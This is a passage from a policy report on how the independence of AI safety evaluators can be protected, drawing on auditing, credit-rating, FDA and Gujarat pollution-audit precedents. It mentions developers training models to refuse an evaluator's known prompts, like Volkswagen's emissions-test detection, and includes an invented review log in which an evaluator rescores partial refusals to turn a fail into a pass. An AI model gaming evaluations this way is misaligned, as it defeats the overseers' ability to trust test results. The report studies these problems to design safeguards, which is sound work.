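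The rule covers oral as well as written advice. According to an SEC staff answer reproduced by the Center for Audit Quality (2011), the period runs until the date the company engages the new auditor, so it includes the last days before the appointment, when an early view is most useful. Companies with nothing to disclose often say so. PLI, a legal education organisation, reproduces a filing in which a company that hired PricewaterhouseCoopers in September 2008 stated that it had not consulted the firm on any of these matters.

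However, the rule covers only the auditor the company hires. If a company consults three firms and hires one, it doesn't have to disclose what the other two said. It also has nothing to disclose under this rule if it consults other firms and then keeps its existing auditor. In the earlier example of three AI evaluators, an equivalent rule would reveal the favourable early view but not the two unfavourable ones. Readers would know that the evaluator had given an early assurance, but they would still underestimate the risk.

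Lennox's American results come from a period when the United States already had strict disclosure rules, which he had expected to make opinion shopping less likely than in Britain. The rules evidently didn't stop it, although his study can't show how much more there would have been without them. In the 1980s, the law review note *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* had already argued that the safeguards were inadequate and proposed centres under the SEC's direction to handle inquiries about disputed accounting.

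American auditing standards put a separate duty on the accountant who gives the second opinion. The profession's Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS) No. 50 of 1986, which SAS No. 97 later amended, became part of the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The current version is *AS 6105*.

Under this standard, an accountant should not agree to write a report on how accounting rules apply to a hypothetical transaction, one that doesn't involve the facts of a specific company. The PCAOB reasons that the accountant cannot know whether the company's own auditor has reached a different conclusion. An accountant may advise on a specific company's real or proposed transaction, or on the type of opinion the company might receive. But the accountant should first consult the current auditor, with management's permission, and find out whether the auditor and management disagree.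 The same applies when the accountant is bidding for the company's business, and to oral advice that the accountant believes the company will treat as an important factor in its decision.

An AI evaluator that followed a similar rule would have to speak to the developer's existing evaluator before giving an opinion. It might learn that the model had failed a test last week, or that the developer had supplied an easier checkpoint the second time. The developer would have less to gain from asking for another opinion, since the new evaluator would hear the existing evaluator's objections as well as the developer's case.

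The standard would do little about a developer that asks three evaluators for their early views before hiring any, because there would be no existing evaluator to consult. Its ban on hypothetical cases applies only to written reports, and investors normally don't see the reports it allows, because those are for the company's use. An accountant bidding for an audit has to take precautions before predicting the audit opinion, but the standard exempts the company's current auditor, so it doesn't restrict early assurances from that auditor.

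### Rules on preliminary ratings

Before 2008, investment banks could show a pool of home loans to several credit rating agencies, hear their initial views and then choose which would rate the resulting bonds. The banks typically paid only the agencies they chose. An agency that gave a cautious initial view could therefore lose the fee, and investors would not learn that the bank had consulted it.

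The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008) describes a settlement with Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. The agencies agreed to charge for an initial review whether or not the bank selected them. Legal Newsline reported that they also agreed to disclose information about every deal submitted for initial review, so that investors could see when an issuer had approached an agency but not used its rating.

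Under the fee reform, an agency lost less money by giving a cautious view, but it could still hope to win the larger job of rating the bonds, or the bank's next deal. The disclosure reform addressed ratings shopping more directly because it covered the agencies that the bank had turned down. If investors saw that Moody's had reviewed a deal but only the other two agencies had rated it, they could ask why. The reason might be innocent, such as price or speed.

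The agreements were also limited to 42 months and to bonds backed by riskier, non-prime home loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. Banks could still shop for ratings of other complex products and still chose which agencies to use.

The European Union put a similar disclosure duty into permanent law. In its 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies, No 1060/2009, the duty applied to structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans or other assets. Agencies had to disclose which of these products had been submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer never contracted for a final rating. A 2013 amendment extended the duty to all entities and debt instruments.

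Unlike Item 304(a)(2), the European rule covers abandoned reviews. It also makes the agency responsible for disclosure, and the agency has less reason than the issuer to hide them. But the rule requires information about what issuers submitted and does not expressly require the agency to publish its preliminary rating. Investors may therefore learn that an issuer abandoned a review but not what the agency had told it. A casual conversation before any formal submission may also fall outside the rule.

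### Whether AI rules require the same disclosure

No AI law appears to require developers or evaluators to disclose reviews they abandoned or never published. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent third-party evaluators were involved, but it does not expressly require them to mention evaluators they consulted and then turned down. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators and to explain their choice of evaluator, but a developer that dropped an evaluator after two days might have no report to send.

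Some newer American proposals would create more opportunities for shopping. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a developer defend itself in court. Under these frameworks, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. If a developer could informally sound out all five Connecticut verifiers, and each had the 20% error rate from the earlier example, it would have a 67.2% chance of finding one that mistakenly favoured an inadequate system. Licensing might reduce each verifier's error rate, but the developer would still gain by asking all five unless someone else chose the verifier.

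A disclosure rule for AI could combine the American and European approaches. The developer would list every evaluator that had access to the model or indicated what finding it was likely to reach, including those the developer did not engage, and each evaluator could confirm or correct its entry. Access to an unreleased model is easy to define and usually leaves a record in the developer's systems. A view given in conversation is harder to capture, and recording it would depend on both sides [keeping a log of their contacts].

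Such a list could also mislead. A developer may drop an evaluator because of a scheduling problem or a security concern, and readers might wrongly assume the evaluator had found something alarming. Publishing the list before launch could also reveal an unannounced model. The developer could address both problems by publishing the list with the system card, along with a short reason for each review that ended early and any reply from the evaluator.

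OpenAI's public announcement of its four embedded evaluators provides some of this protection, because it would be hard for OpenAI to drop one now without anyone noticing. But the announcement doesn't cover evaluators that OpenAI may have approached and not chosen. If a developer announces its evaluators only after hearing their early views, readers have no protection against it having chosen them because those views were favorable.

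## Records of what evaluators and developers tell each other

A published list of evaluators would show who had access to a model, but not what each evaluator told the developer during the review. To find an early assurance afterwards, an outsider needs a *review record*, a dated log of the review's contacts, drafts, tests, model versions and changes. Drug regulation offers a well-documented example of how much information can be lost without a proper record.

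### The aducanumab case

Biogen, an American drug company, developed aducanumab to treat Alzheimer's disease and later sold it as Aduhelm. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug because an independent interim analysis suggested they would fail. Two months later, the company's head of research discussed the data at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the neuroscience office of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Dunn suggested a formal meeting, where the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together.

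According to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges beyond scheduling emails. More than 40 of the other contacts were meetings of a joint working group. An FDA reviewer said Biogen kept the records of these meetings and emailed them to the agency. FDA staff did not archive all of them. The committees' staff counted the contacts by asking both sides for lists and checking them against the documents, but the true total is still unknown.

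The surviving details show why a record should name the participants and include drafts. FDA statisticians attended the working group at first, but the agency stopped inviting them around October 2019, after they questioned the analyses. The FDA and Biogen later wrote a joint briefing document for a meeting of outside advisers, so Biogen saw the agency's responses in draft. At one point the FDA asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section.

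None of the 11 advisers recommended approval, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021 under a faster procedure. That procedure accepts an effect on a biological marker, in this case plaque in the brain, if the effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

The committees do not report that anyone at the FDA promised Biogen approval. The closest thing to a promise in their account is that by late September 2019, about nine months before Biogen completed its application, Dunn had concluded, according to a Biogen document, that the FDA had the information it needed "to coalesce on a path forward". He may have meant that approval was likely, or only that the two sides could plan their next steps. Notes of the undocumented calls might have shown which he meant.

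The FDA had already reviewed its own conduct in spring 2021. It concluded that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", but found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application were inappropriate. It still recommended filing notes on informal contacts, "even if just a bulleted email summary". The committees wanted the FDA to document every substantive interaction with a drug company, specify the few exceptions and train its staff. In its existing guide, the agency told project managers to document substantive calls but did not define "substantive".

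The FDA said it had started making changes consistent with the committees' findings, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). It also defended the contacts in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022), saying, "It is the agency’s job to frequently interact with companies", and that it would continue to do so in the interest of patients.

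The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) later examined the FDA's files on 24 drugs. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reports that the aducanumab file documented five meetings for the year in which Congress had counted at least 40. No other drug's file appeared to omit some meetings entirely, but 24% of the 152 meetings HHS OIG identified across the 24 drugs had neither minutes nor a summary of their own. The FDA agreed to HHS OIG's recommendation to improve its meeting records. In May 2026, HHS OIG closed the recommendation as implemented.

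This does not prove that the contacts caused the approval. The senior officials who supported it cited the trial data and patients' need for a treatment. But the FDA had written guidance and an archive and still lost track of what its staff had discussed with Biogen. A small AI evaluator with a two-week deadline is unlikely to keep better track unless its contract requires a record.

### What a review record would contain

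Current reporting on AI evaluations concentrates on the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines information about a benchmark, the model tested and how the test was run. When the researchers applied it to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. The system leaves decisions about process, such as commitments before a test or changes during it, to mechanisms like *preregistration*, in which researchers file their plan before they start. Even a complete evaluation card would therefore not include a conversation between an evaluator and a developer about the likely result.

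Nobody appears to have proposed a full record of contacts for AI reviews. The list below combines ideas from several sources, and the items without a named source are illustrations.

- **Every substantive contact**, with its date, channel and participants. This adapts what the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees recommended for the FDA.
- **The model version used in each test.** Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID. An evaluator could then identify a version without learning anything about its design.
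- **The pass criteria and any later changes to them.** This extends the preregistration that Reuel and colleagues mention to the whole review.
- **What the record covers and what it leaves out, with reasons.** Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose such a statement for important records in audits of AI agents.
- **Preliminary findings and forecasts**, as close as possible to the words used, with any probability the evaluator gave.
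- **Drafts, requested edits and refused requests for access.**

The next table shows part of an invented log. As in the earlier example, the model must refuse at least 270 of 300 prompts to pass.

| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both sides agree on the pass mark. Partial refusals count as failures. The model version is K-17. |
| 6 | Call between the evaluator's review leader and the developer's launch manager. The evaluator reports 184 refusals in 200 prompts and says a pass is about 85% likely. |
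| 8 | The evaluator asks to see a filter's logs. The developer refuses, citing security. |
| 9 | Testing ends with 266 clear refusals, 8 partial refusals and 26 failures. The evaluator decides to count partial refusals as refusals. |
| 10 | The draft report gives 274 refusals in 300 and calls the safeguards adequate. |

Someone who read only the final report would see a pass and a fairly ordinary counting rule. From the log, a reader would also learn that the model would have failed under the original rule, and that the evaluator changed the rule after forecasting a pass. The change might still be right if the partial refusals contained no useful information, but the evaluator would have to explain it.

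### How an append-only log exposes deletions

A log is less useful if its keeper can edit it after seeing the final result. In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving a trace. Such a log relies on a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a *hash*. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

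A simplified log for an AI review could work as follows:

1. The evaluator writes the first entry, including the time, and calculates its hash. Suppose this is 4c1e, although real hashes are much longer.
2. The second entry contains its own time and text, plus 4c1e. The evaluator hashes all of this together and gets 9b07.
3. The third entry contains 9b07, and the evaluator continues in the same way. Each new hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.
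4. Every evening, the evaluator sends a copy of the log to an outside party, which notes when it arrived.

If someone deletes the second entry a month later, the third still contains the hash 9b07, which no longer matches the entry before it. They could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later hashes, which would take a computer less than a second, but the last hash would then differ from the one in the outside party's copy. Without that copy, the evaluator could rewrite the whole log undetected.

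The outside party could hold the latest hash instead of the full log. It would then learn almost nothing about the review and could still prove that someone had altered the log, but it couldn't recover the deleted text. The copies also help to check times, because an evaluator can write a false time in an entry but can't pretend that an entry written on day 10 was in the copy it sent on day 6.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have altered them without detection. An AI system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade, and logs that its provider controls get the next lowest. Logs get a higher grade if an outside witness holds their hashes, which makes later tampering detectable. The highest grade goes to records produced in a way that also prevents fabrication.

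### How attested evaluation ties a result to a model

*Attested evaluation* is meant to reach that top grade. One form uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or change. The enclave loads the model and the test, and the chip calculates a hash of each. After the test, the chip uses a key that the manufacturer vouches for to sign a statement containing both hashes and the result. Anyone with the statement can check the signature and confirm which model and test produced the result.

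This would stop a developer from presenting a result for a cautious test version as a result for the model it sells, if people could also verify the hash of the model on sale. Bucknall and colleagues think cryptography may eventually provide that guarantee. They describe an early trial of enclaves that could run only benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. The method also suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended conversations like those SecureBio's biologists had with GPT-5.5.

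Neither the log nor the enclave helps with information that nobody put into it. A genuine hash of half a document, for example, is evidence only about that half. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a company that recorded hashes of material at 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the material, and 74 of those readings had stopped exactly at its software's size limit.

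A spoken hint, such as an evaluator telling a launch manager "I wouldn't move the date," leaves no entry in the review record that someone could delete and no test result that a chip could sign. Ghanem and Al-Bander's method assumes that the parties don't collude outside the channels it covers.

It would help a little if the evaluator and the developer kept separate logs. If the developer's log mentioned a call that the evaluator's did not, an inspector could ask both what they had discussed. A contract could also make it a breach to leave any statement about the likely finding out of the logs. But if neither side recorded such a statement, the only evidence of it might be indirect, such as the developer's decision that same afternoon to book advertising for the launch.

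### A test for missing reversals

Recorded forecasts would let outsiders check whether an evaluator reverses itself as often as it should. The illustrative calculation below counts any final finding that isn't favourable, including an inconclusive one, as a reversal.

Suppose an evaluator tells 50 developers, each in a separate review, that they have a 90% chance of passing. If its forecasts are accurate, about five developers should not pass. The chance that all 50 pass is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A perfect record would be a strong sign that something was wrong, even though each report might look reasonable on its own.

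| Reviews with a 90% forecast | Expected reversals | Chance of no reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 22 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 29 | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% |

A perfect record after ten reviews means very little. Even if METR had recorded a 90% forecast in all 22 risk assessments on its list, well-calibrated forecasts would produce a record without reversals about 10% of the time.

Less confident forecasts provide evidence after fewer reviews. If an evaluator gives ten developers a 90% chance and another ten a 70% chance, it should expect four reversals. If those forecasts are accurate, the chance of seeing no reversals in the 20 reviews is 0.9^10 × 0.7^10, or about 1%.

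These figures assume that the reviews are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Real reviews may be correlated because developers use similar safeguards or because the evaluator asks the same questions each time. In an extreme case, the 50 developers might form ten groups of five whose members always pass or fail together. That would leave only ten independent results, and the chance of no reversals would be 35% again. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to show how correlation reduces the value of extra AI auditors. Applied to reviews, the formula implies that 50 results with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair are worth 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 8.5 independent ones for estimating a pass rate.

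A perfect record could also have an innocent explanation. An overly cautious evaluator that forecasts 90% when the true chance is 98% would have no reversals in 50 reviews about 36% of the time. The pass rate might also be high because developers usually repaired the faults the evaluator found before the final test. An inspector would therefore have to look at the reviews themselves, starting with those where the evaluator changed a rule or decided close cases after giving its forecast.

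The test is also poor at finding partial bias. An evaluator that wrongly turns half of its reversals into passes would still have at least one reversal in 50 reviews 92% of the time. Treating zero or one reversal as suspicious would catch this evaluator 28% of the time, but would also wrongly flag an accurate one about 3% of the time.

Every version of the test requires evaluators to record each forecast when they give it. Otherwise, an evaluator could wait for the final finding, log only the forecasts that proved correct, and appear to have a perfect record. Sending a daily copy of the log to an outside party would prevent the evaluator from adding old forecasts later, but not from leaving out forecasts it gave in conversation.

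### Confidentiality and candour

A full review record would contain secrets from both sides. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including their test questions and sometimes their methods. They compare the evaluators' problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised official pollution tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the car behaved. A developer that could read an evaluator's prompts in a shared log might train its model to refuse those particular prompts.

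Keeping separate logs of contacts and tests removes much of this risk. An entry recording that the evaluator gave an 85% forecast on day 6 reveals little about how the model works. Both sides could read the contact log, and each could keep its technical material private. An inspector would need access to both logs to check whether a forecast had affected the scoring. The public could get a short summary with the number of contacts, the dates of any forecasts and the probabilities given.

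Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needed to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues also see a compelling argument for opening evaluators' work to the public so that others can judge its quality. They suggest more openness in less sensitive areas and more privacy where national security is involved.

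People may also talk less freely when they know someone is taking notes, which would be a loss because informal conversation can improve a review. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. An engineer might not mention a faulty monitor if the remark would be logged under their name, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

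A log could record technical conversations in less detail than forecasts. For a conversation about a bug, the date, the topic and the participants' roles would usually be enough, and only an inspector would need the names. For a statement about the likely finding, the log should also include the wording and the names of everyone who heard it. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI could easily have hundreds of conversations, and taking full minutes of each would leave less time for the evaluation.

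Strict rules might move the important conversations elsewhere. The FDA told the congressional investigators that its staff commonly talk to drug companies at conferences, as Dunn had done with Biogen's head of research. AI evaluators and developers could do the same. Evaluators would have less reason to hide a forecast if the rules allowed forecasts and required only a written note of them. A note written from memory the next morning would be less reliable than one made during the conversation, but much better than no note.

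Writing a forecast down could also make it harder for the evaluator to reverse it, because more people would know that the evaluator had contradicted itself. Recording the forecast as a probability helps, because an evaluator that gave a developer a 90% chance of passing can report a failure without breaking a promise.

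## Who appoints, pays and inspects evaluators

A good record can later reveal that an evaluator gave an early assurance, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's reasons for giving one. Many of those reasons exist because the developer chooses the evaluator, often pays it, and decides whether to invite it back. The strongest evidence on what happens when someone else makes these decisions comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

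### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the regulator gave most reports only a cursory look.

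*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that plants were paying auditors for a result rather than a measurement. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then roughly $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. They wouldn't need to if they had agreed on the report's contents beforehand. Such a deal would be an extreme form of early assurance, because the auditor would be selling a promised finding before the first test. The researchers inferred this possibility from the prices and did not observe any deals.

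With the regulator's cooperation, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new arrangement with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a fund raised for the study.
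- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same places and without warning. Half of these visits took place within 10 days of the audit.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

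Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at plants under the old arrangement. At those plants, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Such false reports were 23 percentage points less common under the new arrangement, a fall of about 80%.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and would now see more accurate reports.

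Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under the two arrangements, they still found more truthful reporting under the new one. So the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The plants under the new arrangement got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy started a year later. Duflo and colleagues report evidence that it helped, but that evidence is weaker because they didn't randomly choose which of these auditors would receive it.

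They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business, even with some risk of a check. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

In the earlier invented example, an evaluator that had given an early assurance stood to lose $250,000 of expected future business by reporting an unfavourable finding. If an inspector rechecked 20% of reviews and detected every false pass among them, the penalty for a false pass would have to exceed $1.25 million to outweigh the lost business. If the inspector detected only half of the false passes it rechecked, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million, more than four times Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic audit.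 Few small evaluators could pay that. If the developer had no say in who got the next contract, the evaluator would have much less business to lose, and a far smaller penalty might be enough.

### Checking an AI evaluation a second time

Some AI results are easier to recheck than pollution because a saved checkpoint stays the same, while a factory's emissions change from week to week. In the previous section's invented log, the evaluator forecast a pass and then counted eight partial refusals as refusals. If an inspector rescored a random 60 of the 300 answers, the sample would have about an 84% chance of including at least one of those eight, but the inspector would need the original scoring rule to recognise the change.

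Open-ended searches are much harder to check. A team that honestly reports finding no universal jailbreak may not have been skilled or lucky enough to find one. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5, AISI found a jailbreak that did not show up in an unnamed partner's tests. If the partner's fee had depended on matching AISI's result, the partner would have lost money for reporting its own test correctly.

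An alternative is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An oversight body could similarly arrange for an evaluator to receive a checkpoint with a weakened safeguard. An evaluator that had already decided the model was fine might miss it. But a ten-day review leaves little time for this, and the developer would have to prepare the checkpoint without warning the evaluator. The test would also show only whether the evaluator finds faults like the planted one.

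Paying evaluators for accuracy may do more to prevent deliberate false reports than unintended bias. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment remained badly biased despite a bonus for accuracy. Bazerman, who co-wrote that study, and others had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues regard their experiment in Gujarat as a test of whether better incentives can still improve reporting, and the incentives clearly did so there. But auditors who skip measurements know they are doing it, while an AI evaluator may not realize they are being too generous with half-refusals.

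The field of AI evaluation is also much smaller and more specialised. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could do the same standard job. A developer that needs an expert in biological weapons might have only two or three suitable evaluators to choose from, and one of them may already have worked on the model. The Gujarat regulator could also order a plant's electricity cut off, whereas an honest report about an AI model might change little if no one can act on it or if the developer is free to launch anyway.

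Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Auditing in Gujarat was also unusually bad before the experiment, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results on a similar scale. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI scheme would improve findings. The experiment is stronger evidence that the same auditors can report quite differently when someone else appoints, pays and checks them.

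### Inspection by a public board

The United States left the choice of auditor with the company and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors. The change followed scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the board decides which firms may audit public companies, reads the files of selected audits, investigates firms and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

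An inspector who reads an auditor's file without repeating the measurements can see whether the auditor followed the standards and had enough evidence for its opinion, but may not discover that the evidence was wrong. The file may be more useful for early assurances, because it could contain both the forecast and a later change to the scoring.

The Gujarat results support checking auditors as part of a package, but they don't test a board of this kind. Other research that Duflo and colleagues cite is also only indirect evidence. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the probability of an audit was reasonably high. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a credit rating agency where one team issued ratings and another monitored them. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, judged complex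 securities more accurately.

Inspection has not removed the problems in American auditing. The evidence linking late dismissals of auditors to opinion shopping comes from 2005 to 2011, when the PCAOB was already operating. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the auditors who became more lenient after a client had published its earnings also worked in a profession subject to inspection. Neither study compared inspected auditors with uninspected ones, so inspection could still have reduced both problems.

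Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. Government would give final approval to its standards, and it could hold evaluators accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. A board could plausibly inspect every evaluator in a field of a few dozen. It could also run the earlier test for missing reversals across many reviews.

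Such a board might struggle to find inspectors who have not worked for an AI company or an evaluator. It would also need access to developers' secrets, which would give companies another reason to resist it.

### Rules on money and staff

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for evaluators. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to seek out a favourable evaluator. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait for a *cooling-off period*. This would reduce the temptation for testers to please a possible future employer. It could also make it harder for evaluators to recruit, since many people with the right skills work at the companies under review.

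A small evaluator's staff may have a financial interest even if the organisation takes no money from developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that people who leave an AI company may own shares in it that they can't sell for some time. A former employee in that position could lose money if an unfavourable report delayed a launch. Keeping that person off the review would remove the conflict of interest, while disclosure would only let readers know about it.

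Industry standards can fill some gaps before legislation does, and AEF-1 is one attempt. But because the standard is voluntary, an evaluator desperate for access can still accept worse conditions, and an evaluator that refuses them has little protection against a competitor that accepts.

### A common fund for evaluations

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for each leading company. Even $10 million would pay for about 16 basic audits at $600,000 each, the upper estimate from Brundage and colleagues.

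Appointment and payment would work much as in the Gujarat arrangement. The developer would no longer award the contracts, so an evaluator would have no reason to give an early assurance in the hope of getting another one. The developer also couldn't shop among evaluators.

The plan would give evaluators a protected channel for reporting interference and would rotate evaluators that work with a single company. Rotation would stop relationships from becoming too comfortable, but each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation alone may not be enough, since auditors there already faced a three-year limit and still filed false reports.

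The fund would need protection from the companies that finance it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, provide the initial funding. They propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would keep developers out of individual appointments, but a company could still threaten to stop contributing after a critical report unless a law or binding contract prevented it.

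A common fund also doesn't solve the problem of access. If the fund assigned METR to a review but the developer decided how much METR could see, the evaluator would still have a reason to keep the developer happy. The fund would have to agree on minimum access before assigning an evaluator.

### Insurance instead of chosen verifiers

Some policymakers want private organisations to do more of the work of regulating AI. Under these proposals, the state sets safety goals and licenses *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do and can update technical standards more quickly. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls a version of this "regulatory markets".

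AI Frontiers objects that an IVO has a financial reason to lower its standards if developers choose and pay it, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would assess the developer's risks. The developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay claims if it misjudged the risks and an accident happened.

In the earlier reversal rule, insurance raises *L*, the evaluator's own loss from a wrong pass. With *F* = 1 and a reversal cost of 3, raising *L* from 4 to 39 would lower the threshold for reporting a fail from 80% to 10%. Insurance has this effect only if the insurer makes the assessment itself or passes some of the loss on to the evaluator it hires. An outside evaluator on a fixed fee might still give the insurer's sales team an early assurance to help sell the policy.

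The TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, medical devices and much else, are a historical precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association became the first TÜV.

But boiler accidents were local, and insurers could use past accidents to price new policies. Koivula and Tlaie, who support insurance discounts for companies with credible evaluations, acknowledge that the systemic and global risks of AI are much harder to price. One serious failure could affect many customers at once, and there may be no earlier accidents from which to estimate its likelihood. According to Brundage and colleagues, insurers have already asked governments to decide whether insurance policies may exclude AI risks.

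An insurer also cares only about losses it might have to pay. If an accident causes $50 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer bears 2% of the loss. If the law doesn't make the developer liable for the damage, the insurer may bear none of it. Insurers might therefore assess ordinary harms carefully, but do much weaker assessments of the catastrophic risks that pre-release reviews are largely meant to find.

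### Rules in force and under discussion

Most of the current rules restrict the evaluator's financial interests but leave the developer free to choose it.

| Measure | What it requires | Date | Independence of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency must write criteria for designating IVOs; developers need not hire one | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
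| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law must register | 1 January 2029 | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers of advanced AI must get a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | No financial interest in each other; pay may not depend on the result |
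| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it agree to outside assessments in certain situations | Applies to signatories | Signatories explain their choice of evaluator |
| White House Accord | Six companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Calls for an "independent" evaluator but appoints none |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Developers would typically choose and pay the IVO |

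California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers had reported that the bill failed. The version the legislature passed lacks the protection from lawsuits that an earlier version offered. Courts may consider an audit under the law's standards as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle a case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

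GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says an IVO should reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Each IVO must also tell the state every year about changes in its funding. These provisions may discourage the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator on a fixed fee could meet them and still hope for another contract from the developer.

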